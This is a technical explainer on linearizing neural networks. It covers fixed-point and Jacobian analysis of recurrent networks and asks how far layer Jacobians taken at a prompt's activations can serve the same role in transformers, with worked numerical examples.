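# Linearizing transformers around an input: can layer Jacobians do the work of fixed-point analysis?

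## Linear approximation, recurrent networks and transformer blocks

Linearization replaces a nonlinear function with a linear one near a chosen point. Researchers use it to study how trained neural networks solve their tasks, because linear algebra can describe a linear function completely and no comparable tools exist for nonlinear functions. It has worked well for recurrent neural networks, which researchers linearize around states that the network leaves unchanged. Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, have no such states in ordinary use, but several groups have linearized them around the internal activations that a given prompt produces. Judging what they gained requires a little calculus and linear algebra, and the equations of both kinds of network.

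### Taylor approximation and the Jacobian

Take the function f(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its usual names are Swish and SiLU, and many language models contain millions of copies of it. At x = 2 the function has the value 1.762 and the slope 1.091. The first-order Taylor approximation at that point is the tangent line:

f(2 + δ) ≈ 1.762 + 1.091 δ

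At x = 2.1 the line gives 1.8707, and the true value is 1.8709. At x = −2 the line gives −2.60, and the true value is −0.24. The approximation is very accurate for small steps and useless for large ones. The range over which it stays accurate depends on how fast the slope changes, so it can't be determined from the slope alone.

The tangent line is affine rather than linear, because it has a constant term, 1.762, and a linear function must map zero to zero. This constant accounts for much of the difference between recurrent networks and transformers.

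A network layer takes a vector in and gives a vector out, so a single slope becomes a table of slopes. The Jacobian J of a function F is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. The approximation keeps its form:

F(x* + δ) ≈ F(x*) + J(x*) δ

For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, J has about 16.8 million entries. Standard software computes them by automatic differentiation rather than estimating them numerically, so papers call these Jacobians "exact". An exact derivative doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation stays accurate at any given distance from x*.

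### Recurrent networks and fixed points

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state h, a vector, and updates it at each time step from its previous value and the current input u:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, u_t)

The function F and its weights are the same at every step. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) expands this update around a state h* and an input u*. The result is a constant F(h*, u*), plus one Jacobian times the state's deviation from h*, plus a second Jacobian times the input's deviation from u*.

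Now suppose that h* is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays at u*. Then F(h*, u*) is simply h*. Subtract it from both sides, hold the input still, and the constant is gone:

h_t − h* ≈ J (h_{t−1} − h*)

As long as the state stays close to the fixed point h*, each step approximately multiplies its deviation from h* by J, the Jacobian at h*, so k steps multiply the deviation by J^k. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) extended this approximation to slow points, which are states that the update changes very little. The approximation at a slow point has a leftover constant term, but it is small enough to neglect on the time scale at which the network operates.

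### Eigenvalues and singular values

The eigenvalues of J describe what happens when J is applied repeatedly. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor, so k applications rescale that direction by λ^k. A deviation along it dies out if |λ| is below one, grows if |λ| is above one, and persists if |λ| is very close to one, which is one way for a network to hold a memory. A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors while stretching or shrinking them.

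Singular values instead measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in a single application. The matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Each singular value pairs an input direction with an output direction, and the two can be completely different.

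The eigenvalues and singular values of a matrix can differ greatly. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.25) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25, so applying it repeatedly shrinks every vector toward zero. But a single application sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.25), which is about ten times as long, and the matrix's largest singular value is 10.02. After ten applications, the vector's length is about 0.04. This matrix is non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. For a normal matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so this difference cannot arise.

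Singular values cannot detect rotation. A quarter-turn of the plane and the identity matrix both have singular values of one and one, but their eigenvalues differ. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) criticize earlier spectral studies of transformers for this reason, since those studies relied on singular values.

### The transformer block

A transformer language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every later layer adds something to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. The layers come in blocks, each an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (MLP is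 short for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Write h_ℓ for the residual stream entering block ℓ. The block then computes

a_ℓ = h_ℓ + Attn_ℓ(Norm(h_ℓ))

h_{ℓ+1} = a_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(Norm(a_ℓ))

This is the pre-normalization form, which *Spike No More* (2023) describes as the de facto standard. The bare h_ℓ and a_ℓ at the front of each line are the skip connections. After the last block, the model applies one more normalization and then a matrix that converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

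All the nonlinearity sits in three places.

The first is Norm. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which takes less compute, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Doubling the vector leaves the result of either one the same, which is not true of any linear function except zero. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which approximates part of a model by a matrix and a constant, lists this insensitivity to scale as a limitation of its simple formula.

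Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, uses a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of linear projections of the normalized vectors. This operation would be linear if the weights were constant, but they depend on the same vectors.

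The MLP works on each position separately. In Llama 3, as described in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), the MLP applies two linear projections to the normalized vector, passes one result through a nonlinearity such as Swish, multiplies the two entry by entry, and projects the product back to the width of the residual stream.

Model families differ in where they put the normalization. In the original transformer, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out step by step, it comes after the addition and so acts on the whole sum. The open OLMo 2 models normalize each sublayer's output just before adding it, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same arrangement for OLMo 3 and the pre-normalization form for Llama 3.1. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both inputs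 and outputs, as *LayerRoPE* (2026) records. Every one of these newer arrangements leaves the skip connection untouched, so one can write any of their blocks as

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

with everything complicated inside f_ℓ. The layer Jacobian is then the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f_ℓ. In the original arrangement the normalization's own Jacobian multiplies that whole sum, and the identity no longer stands apart.

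The compact notation hides the fact that a block's input is the whole sequence of vectors, because attention mixes positions. The full Jacobian therefore has a separate submatrix for every pair of positions. For ten tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, it has 40,960 rows and a hundred submatrices, of which 55 can be nonzero because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. Inspecting a matrix this large for every prompt is impractical, so researchers usually pick one submatrix, average over many, or run the block on one token alone, and these methods give different matrices.

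### Depth as time

A transformer block, written as h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ), looks like one time step of a dynamical system. The residual stream is the state, and a forward pass produces a trajectory. The update also resembles Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, which moves a state forward by adding its current velocity times a step length. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) traces the trajectory view of transformers to this resemblance.

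Treating transformer blocks as steps of a recurrent network is a useful analogy, but it has limits. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) track the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B from sublayer to sublayer as a moving point, but acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. A recurrent network applies the same function at every step, while a transformer applies a different function f_ℓ, with its own weights, at each block, and stops after 32 blocks in Llama 3.1 8B or 42 in Google's Gemma 4 E4B. A state that one block leaves unchanged therefore need not be a fixed point of the next. Time in a recurrent network runs along the sequence, with a new input at every step, whereas in this analogy it runs through the transformer's layers. The whole prompt is present at the start, and position in the sequence becomes part of the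 state.

Eigenvalues are useful mainly for predicting what happens when a matrix acts repeatedly, but each layer Jacobian in a standard transformer acts only once per pass. The constant term also remains, because f_ℓ(h_ℓ) is generally not zero at the activations a prompt produces.

### What a substitute would have to deliver

Fixed-point analysis produces a short list of linear systems. For a 1,000-unit network that Sussillo and Barak trained to remember three bits, it produced 26. The method is appealing because these few systems describe much of the network's behaviour. Each covers a neighbourhood of states, and its eigenvalues indicate where a nearby state is heading. The paths for many different inputs pass close to the same few points, so the explanation also applies to untested inputs.

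Taking a Jacobian at an input requires no search, since every prompt supplies one at every block, but it produces many matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed one for each of 1,000 text samples at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 blocks, or 32,000 for one model. The question is which parts of the fixed-point result still hold for these Jacobians: whether one predicts anything beyond the exact activations it came from, whether it reveals a mechanism, and whether thousands of them can be reduced to a few.

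The literature calls four different objects "linear", which makes this question harder to answer. We can use the Swish function to distinguish them, with x = −1, 0 and 2 standing in for three prompts.

- A regression fitted across inputs is the one linear map that best carries the recorded vectors of one layer to those of the next. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how close to linear this relation is, and *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a separate operator for each topic. The best straight line through the three Swish points has slope 0.71.
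- A true Jacobian is the derivative at one input. At x = 2 the slope is 1.09.
- A detached Jacobian, the subject of Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, is what differentiation gives when attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates stay frozen at their values for one input. Freezing the sigmoid at x = 2 gives slope 0.88.
- An averaged Jacobian is the mean of true Jacobians over many contexts, a thousand prompts in the case of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The mean of the three Swish slopes is 0.55.

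The true and detached Jacobians are the easiest pair to confuse, since both belong to a single input. At an input of 2, the detached slope times the input gives the function's exact value, 1.762, with no constant needed, while the true slope times the input gives 2.18. When the input moves to 2.1 and both slopes stay fixed, the detached slope gives 1.850, but the function's value is 1.871. This error is nearly a hundred times that of the tangent line, which uses the true slope plus a constant.

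## What linearization around fixed points achieved in recurrent networks

Fixed-point analysis begins with a search, because a trained network's weights don't show directly where its fixed points are. Sussillo and Barak wrote their networks in continuous time, so that F(x) is the velocity of the state x and a fixed point is a state with zero velocity. Running such a network forward leads only to stable fixed points, and running it backward leads only to points that repel in every direction. Neither leads to a saddle, which attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others, and saddles turned out to explain much of what the networks did. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimized

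q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

This quantity is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and small wherever the state moves slowly. For a network that updates in discrete steps, the change over one step, F(h) − h, replaces the velocity.

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Pick some of those states at random and minimize q from each one, holding the input constant.
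3. Keep the points where q is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Check the predictions of the linear systems against the full network.

In discrete time, an eigenvalue λ has a time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, and one of 0.99 gives about 100. In continuous time, a deviation decays if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive, and the imaginary part gives the rotation frequency.

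### A network with one unit

A recurrent network with a single unit can have the update h' = tanh(1.5h), where h' is the next state and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. This update has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.859. Its slope is 1.5 at zero and about 0.39 at the other two. Zero is therefore unstable, while ±0.859 are stable because each step shrinks a small deviation from them to about 39% of its size. Any positive state ends up at 0.859 and any negative state at −0.859, so the unit stores one bit, and the three fixed points and their slopes describe its behavior.

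From h = 0.4, the state moves to 0.537, 0.667, 0.762, 0.815 and 0.841 as it approaches 0.859. Minimizing q from the same start leads to zero instead, because q falls in that direction. This is how the search reaches unstable points that a simulation would never settle on.

Linearizing at 0.4 is misleading. The slope there is about 1.07, which would mean instability at a fixed point, although the state is heading to a stable one. The slope correctly describes the next step, in which two states very close to 0.4 move 7% farther apart. But at 0.537 the slope is already down to 0.83 and the states start to converge, so predicting their separation over several steps requires multiplying the slopes at each step rather than raising one slope to a power. The constant term also adds error. The tangent line at 0.4 is 0.537 + 1.067(h − 0.4), and applying it five times from 0.4 gives 1.18, which tanh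 can't produce.

Sussillo and Barak have a criterion that excludes such points. For a deviation δ from the candidate point x*, they require the linear term in the Taylor expansion of the velocity to exceed both the constant term and the quadratic term:

|F'(x*) δ| > |F(x*)|

|F'(x*) δ| > |½ δ F''(x*) δ|

For the linear term to dominate, δ must be large enough that the linear term outweighs the constant term, but small enough that it also outweighs the quadratic term. At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so the minimum size is zero and some neighbourhood always works. At a slow point the minimum is above zero but below the maximum, so the usable deviations form a ring around the point. At h = 0.4, taking the one-step change as the velocity, δ would have to be larger than 2.03 and smaller than 0.08, so no deviation works.

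### Memories, oscillations and running averages

In the three-bit memory network, brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three input lines, and each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its line. Sussillo and Barak started 600 searches for fixed points from states along the network's transitions. Of the 26 they found, eight are stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction that lie between the stable points. The last two have four unstable directions each and serve no obvious purpose.

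To test whether the network uses the saddle between two memories, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. Larger pulses carried the state closer to the saddle until, at some size, the state crossed it and settled in the other memory. The saddle thus marks how far an input must push the state to flip the bit.

Their second network had 200 units. It received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies and had to output a sine wave of that frequency. Each input value produced its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with exactly two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency. This match is surprising because the oscillations run far from the fixed points, where one would expect a linear approximation to fail. Sussillo and Barak found that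 the linear term of the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories.

Slow points can matter as much as fixed ones. Sussillo and Barak describe a two-variable system in which slightly changing one parameter makes two fixed points merge and vanish. Trajectories still converge on the region where the points were and slow down as they pass through it. Minimizing q locates this "ghost", where the Jacobian has one strongly attracting direction and one with eigenvalue zero, along which the state drifts.

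A network of 100 units, trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, relied mainly on slow points. It stored the two values as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of these points. Sussillo and Barak ran their most demanding check on this network. They replaced it with 2,000 linear systems, one per slow point, and at every moment used the system whose point was closest to the current state. The full network processed each pulse, and then the linear systems ran alone for 20 simulated seconds. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the value before it. The pulses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their variance is 0.33. Relative to that variance, the newest value was preserved nearly exactly and the older one with a noticeable error.

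Sussillo and Barak had chosen simple tasks on purpose, and they left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

### The Hartman–Grobman theorem and its limits

The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports part of this practice. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where the Jacobian of the discrete-time update is invertible and has no eigenvalue of absolute value one. Near such a point, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the nonlinear update into its linear part, so nearby states approach or leave the point in the same pattern as in the linear system. All three fixed points of tanh(1.5h) are hyperbolic.

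The guarantee is only qualitative. Zhang, Lu and Zhang (2017) point out in *Differentiability of the conjugacy in the Hartman-Grobman Theorem* that the change of coordinates is in general not smooth, no matter how smooth the original system is, and that it can stretch small distances by unboundedly large factors. So the theorem doesn't bound the error of a predicted state. It also doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood in which it holds.

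A more serious gap concerns line attractors, which are curves of fixed points that attract nearby states. A network can use one to store a continuous quantity as a position along the curve. A state nudged along the curve stays at its new position, so the Jacobian at each fixed point has an eigenvalue of one, and none of these points is hyperbolic. With an eigenvalue of one, the linear part can't determine whether a fixed point is stable. For example, the updates h' = h − h³ and h' = h + h³ both have slope 1 at zero, but zero attracts nearby states under the first and repels them under the second.

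*Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity* (2025) extends the theorem to some non-hyperbolic points of continuous-time systems, provided that every nearby state eventually returns to the point. States near a line attractor return to the line, but generally at a different place, so the extension doesn't cover line attractors. Smith and colleagues raise the problem of non-hyperbolic points but say it hasn't seemed to cause major trouble in practice. The case for linearizing along a line attractor therefore depends on comparing the linearization with the full network, and some of these comparisons have been made on a language task.

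### A line attractor for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on each of three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. They counted a state as an approximate fixed point if q, here the squared one-step change averaged over units, was below 10⁻⁸. The points lay along a curve aligned with the network's output weights.

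The main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states. Nearly all eigenvalues at the fixed points corresponded to modes that decay quickly. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens and the next two around 100, while a Yelp review averages about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end.

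The linear system also shows how a word gets into this memory. Let J_inp be the Jacobian with respect to the input. A word x that arrives k steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

Σ λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

summed over all modes a. Here r_a is the eigenvector of mode a, and ℓ_a is its left eigenvector, a row of the inverse of the matrix that has the eigenvectors as columns. The product ℓ_a · J_inp x is the share of the word's immediate effect that enters the mode, λ_a^k is the fraction that survives, and r_a is the direction in which the network stores it. For the slowest mode λ is close to one, so the word's position in the review hardly matters.

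Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed ℓ · J_inp x for this mode and averaged it over 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At all the fixed points, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The vector r was closely aligned with the curve. The network moves its state one way along the line for "amazing" and the other way for "horrible", in effect counting positive and negative words. The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was the plainest architecture on Yelp, whose states showed an unstable oscillation.

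The linear systems reproduced the mechanism better than the behaviour. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized around the nearest fixed point and predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. They measured this error relative to the length of the whole state vector, so when the state moves little, the error can look small even if the predicted change is poor. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained on the task from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so a linear system is expressive enough for the task, and the loss presumably comes from the accumulation of small approximation errors.

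### Words that change the response to the next word

A model that only counts words can't distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each test review, and accuracy dropped by about 4%, to nearly that of a model that ignores word order. The line attractor alone didn't account for this difference.

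To find what did, they took Jacobians away from the fixed points. Let h_mod be the state just after the network has processed a word such as "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expanded the update there in the input only, and for a single step:

h_t − F(h_mod, 0) ≈ J_inp(h_mod) x_t

The full network computes the constant F(h_mod, 0) exactly, and the Jacobian has to predict only how the next word would change the result. Subtracting the input Jacobian at a fixed point on the line attractor from this one then measured how much one word alters the response to whatever follows it.

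They computed this difference for the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data, using a GRU, another gated architecture. Most words changed the Jacobian very little. The words that changed it by more than a chosen threshold included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" and, less obviously, "two" and "poisoning". Each of these words pushed the state off the line attractor, and the state relaxed back over five to ten steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in the displaced states, and negating and intensifying words lay in different parts of the plane they span. The average time constants along the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, in line with human annotators' estimates of how many words a negation affects.

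The earlier analysis had missed the plane because it lies outside the two directions in which the states vary most. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in the plane at every step, the network could no longer handle modifiers but still added up positive and negative words. They also noticed that the network's learned starting state lies off the line, at a point where it emphasizes the opening words of a review. Removing the starting state's component in the plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, while removing its component in a random plane did not lower accuracy.

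The Jacobians at many different states reduced to a short formula. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo wrote the input Jacobian at h_mod as the one at the fixed point h* plus a few fixed matrices A_p, each scaled by how far the state had moved along a direction m_p:

J_inp(h_mod) ≈ J_inp(h*) + Σ ((h_mod − h*) · m_p) A_p

One such matrix captured 83% of the variation, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. They built the same structure into a simple word-counting model, adding modifier words whose effects fade and extra weights for the start and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, because the added structure was derived from the GRU's Jacobians.

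Of the recurrent studies, this one comes closest to taking a Jacobian at an input. It succeeded with states far from any fixed point, but it addressed only a single step, and the line attractor was both the baseline for comparison and the place the state returned to.

### Learning where to expand

Fixed-point analysis as usually practised doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state, and its errors grow when the linear systems run for long. Smith and colleagues dealt with both problems by training a second system alongside the recurrent network. The second system has its own state a_t. At each step, a small auxiliary network takes the previous state a_{t−1} and outputs an expansion point e_t, and the state then follows

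a_t − e_t = J_rec(e_t) (a_{t−1} − e_t) + J_inp(e_t) (u_t − u*)

J_rec and J_inp are the recurrent network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input, evaluated at e_t and a reference input u*. The equation has no constant term, which is correct only if e_t is a fixed point, so the training objective heavily penalizes the squared distance between e_t and F(e_t, u*). It also penalizes the squared distance between a_t and the recurrent network's state. Both systems must also perform the task. Smith and colleagues call the result a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system because it switches between linear systems as e_t changes.

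On a version of the three-bit memory task, the switching system ran through whole trials of 25 steps without correction. Its error was much lower than the standard method's, even though the standard method started from the true state before every step. In another task, a context signal selected which of two noisy inputs the network should add up. The expansion points formed two line attractors, one for each context. In each context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and stored the sum, while the others decayed rapidly.

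Smith and colleagues also inserted the system into LFADS, a model that infers hidden dynamics from neural recordings, and fitted it to 2,296 trials of a monkey reaching. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system described all 108 kinds of reach.

Joint training can change the network, which qualifies these results. An ordinary network solved the memory task with stable fixed points for the memories and saddles between them, while the jointly trained one had eight marginally stable points (points with some eigenvalues very close to one) and no saddles. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, it also moved to the new arrangement. The solutions to the other two tasks changed little. The low error on the memory task therefore came from a network that joint training had made easy to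 linearize, and it doesn't show that an ordinary network would be as easy to linearize. The older search for fixed points remains the relevant method for a model that has already been trained.

### Doubts about completeness

A numerical search can't guarantee that it finds every fixed point, because it starts from states the network visited. It can also stop at a local minimum of q where the state is still moving. *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction* acknowledges this but counts such minima as fixed points because they behave similarly. Sussillo and Barak couldn't rule out that the two fixed points in their averaging network were ghosts, meaning local minima where q is not quite zero, but q there was around 10⁻²¹, too small to make a practical difference.

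Researchers also choose the cut-off. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counts a state as a fixed point when q is below 0.0001 and as a slow point when q is below 0.01. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ and reported similar results with others. The definitions of q differ slightly, so these numbers can't be compared exactly, but a fixed point in one study may count only as a slow point in another.

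Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) show in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* how to find every fixed point of a network whose units have responses made of straight segments. These units divide the state space into regions where the network is exactly linear, so it is enough to solve one set of linear equations per region. With N units that have a single kink each, there are 2^N regions, far too many to check. But if the connection matrix has a low rank R, the relevant states fill only an R-dimensional subspace, and the number of regions it crosses grows no faster than N^R. For 100 units and rank two, that means at most 5,051 regions rather than about 10³⁰. The LSTMs and GRUs of the sentiment studies use smooth functions, so they fall outside this class.

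Even a complete list of fixed points wouldn't guarantee that linear systems are enough to describe the network. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits nonlinear models on curved surfaces tangent to the eigenvector directions at a fixed point, so they can capture nonlinear dynamics that a linear model can't.

Changing inputs are also a difficulty, because a fixed point exists only for a constant input. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* mostly holds the input constant within each period of a task, and *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* concentrates on the delay after a stimulus. In text, the input changes with every word. The sentiment studies used zero input as their reference, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results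 with the average word embedding, which is very close to zero.

### What fixed-point analysis supplies

Where it works, fixed-point analysis gives a researcher the following, and each item depends on some property of the network.

- Few expansion points. A line attractor has hundreds, but they form a single curve, and the leading eigenvector has the same role all along it.
- Linear systems without a constant term, or with a negligible one at slow points.
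- A map that applies again at the next step, as long as the state stays nearby and the weights don't change. Only this repetition turns an eigenvalue into a time constant.
- Claims about stability, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem backs at hyperbolic points.
- A mechanism that covers many inputs. The sentiment network, for example, has the same line attractor whichever review it is processing.

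## What the mathematics allows when there is no fixed point

Calculus and linear algebra already determine much of what linear systems taken at a prompt's activations can describe, whatever the weights of the model.

### Expanding around a run

Write F_ℓ for the whole of block ℓ, so that h_{ℓ+1} = F_ℓ(h_ℓ), and let h̄_0, h̄_1, … be the activations that one prompt produces. Expanding each block around its own activation gives

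h_{ℓ+1} ≈ J_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ, where c_ℓ = F_ℓ(h̄_ℓ) − J_ℓ h̄_ℓ

At a fixed point, subtracting the same vector from both sides removes the constant. Along a run, one has to subtract h̄_{ℓ+1} on the left and h̄_ℓ on the right. This works because the reference run obeys the model's own equations, so F_ℓ(h̄_ℓ) is exactly h̄_{ℓ+1}. The deviation δ_ℓ = h_ℓ − h̄_ℓ of a second, nearby run then follows

δ_{ℓ+1} ≈ J_ℓ δ_ℓ

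Engineers call this a linear time-varying system because the matrix changes from step to step. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use it to plan how vectors added at one layer will affect later layers. It suits this task because it describes differences between runs. It doesn't describe how the reference run produced its own output, because the subtraction removed the constants that contain that information.

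A sublayer that acts on just two numbers makes this concrete. It divides both by their root mean square, multiplies the results together as a gated MLP does, and adds five times the product to the first number:

s(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + 10 h₁h₂/(h₁² + h₂²), h₂)

At the point (1, 7) the output is (2.4, 7). The first output has derivatives 2.344 and −0.192, so its linear approximation is 2.344 h₁ − 0.192 h₂ + 1.4. If a second run arrives at (1.1, 7), the Jacobian predicts, without using the constant 1.4, that the first output is 0.234 larger. That gives 2.634, which agrees with the true value to three decimals.

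The constant cancels only if the reference is a real run. Skifstad and colleagues instead use the mean activations of a set of prompts, so they don't have to compute new Jacobians for every prompt. But a nonlinear block doesn't generally map the mean of its inputs to the mean of its outputs. For example, the points (1, 7) and (7, 1) have the mean (4, 4). The sublayer above maps them to outputs with the mean (5.4, 4), but maps (4, 4) to (9, 4). The mismatch at each layer, ε_ℓ = h̄_{ℓ+1} − F_ℓ(h̄_ℓ), remains in the deviation equation as a constant, which Skifstad and colleagues include in their error analysis.

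### What the constant term contains

Near a slow point of a recurrent network, the leftover constant is small enough to ignore. In a transformer it is usually large, and we can say exactly what it contains for a single sublayer.

Consider any sublayer that normalizes its input, as in Llama 3.1:

s(h) = h + g(norm(h))

Here g is attention or an MLP. Multiplying h by a positive number α leaves norm(h) unchanged, so

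s(αh) = αh + g(norm(h))

The last term doesn't depend on α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 therefore gives

J_s(h) h = h

Multiplying the true Jacobian by the activation h at which it was taken gives h. The sublayer's output is h + g(norm(h)), so the product omits the sublayer's contribution, g(norm(h)), which is entirely in the constant term. In the two-number example, the first row of the Jacobian times (1, 7) is 2.344 − 1.344 = 1, which leaves out the 1.4 that the sublayer added.

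The function g can be anything, with or without bias terms. The only approximation comes from the small constant e that implementations add to the mean square m of the entries to avoid division by zero. Because of e, the Jacobian times h contains an extra fraction e/(m + e) of g's linear response to the normalized vector. With e = 10⁻⁵, this fraction is 0.001% for entries around 1 in size and 9% for entries around 0.01, so the identity is less exact where the residual stream is very small.

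For attention, the result applies to each token position separately. Rescaling an earlier token's vector doesn't change its normalized version, so it doesn't change what attention passes to a later token. The submatrix of the Jacobian that links the two positions therefore gives zero when multiplied by the earlier token's vector, even if the later position copies all of that token's content. The final normalization has no skip connection, so multiplying the derivative of any vocabulary score by the vector entering that normalization also gives zero, apart from the same small correction.

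The identity doesn't extend to a full block with two sublayers in sequence. Let u be the output of attention and D the derivative of the MLP's contribution with respect to its input a = h + u. The attention sublayer's Jacobian returns h, and then the MLP sublayer's Jacobian, I + D, acts on h rather than on a. Since D a = 0, the result is

J_block h = h − D u

The block's output is h plus the attention output and the MLP output, so the product still omits both of these and also includes an unrelated term. The identity also fails for models like OLMo 2 that normalize only a sublayer's output, but it holds for the sublayers of Gemma 2, which normalize both the input and the output.

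This affects a derivation by Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They write the last token's activation as x^{l} = (I + J) x^{l−1}, with J the block's Jacobian without the skip connection, and multiply these equations across all layers. Assuming that every J has the same singular values and the same singular vectors on both sides, they conclude that the activation's length can grow exponentially with depth. But the equation has no constant term. For one sublayer, J x is zero, so the equation predicts that the activation never changes. For a two-sublayer block, the equation retains only the −D u term. The equation is valid for small deviations from a run, but it can't explain the growth of the activation itself. Aubry and colleagues also measured the Jacobians and the growth directly, and those results don't depend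 on the derivation.

### Products of different matrices

Deviations pass through one Jacobian after another, so over a stack of L blocks

δ_L ≈ J_{L−1} ⋯ J_1 J_0 δ_0

In a recurrent network near a fixed point, all these factors are the same matrix, and its eigenvalues determine the long-run behavior. When the factors differ, their individual eigenvalues don't even determine whether a perturbation grows or shrinks. Let A be the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), and let Aᵀ be its transpose. Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so repeatedly applying either one eventually shrinks every vector. But applying A and then Aᵀ gives the matrix with rows (0.25, 2) and (2, 16.25), whose eigenvalues are about 16.5 and 0.004. Ten applications of A shrink every vector to at most 8% of its original length, while ten applications that alternate between A and Aᵀ can lengthen a vector about 1.2 million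 times.

A product of matrices can also shrink every vector even when each matrix stretches some vectors. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) each have an eigenvalue of 2, which would mean instability at a fixed point, but their product shrinks every vector to a fifth of its length.

The singular values of the whole product of layer Jacobians, called the cumulative Jacobian, describe growth. For the largest singular value, the input direction is the direction in which a small change at the first layer has the greatest effect on the last, and the output direction is where that effect appears. These two vectors partly replace the left and right eigenvectors in the sentiment networks, where the left eigenvector determined what a word added to memory and the right eigenvector determined where the network stored it.

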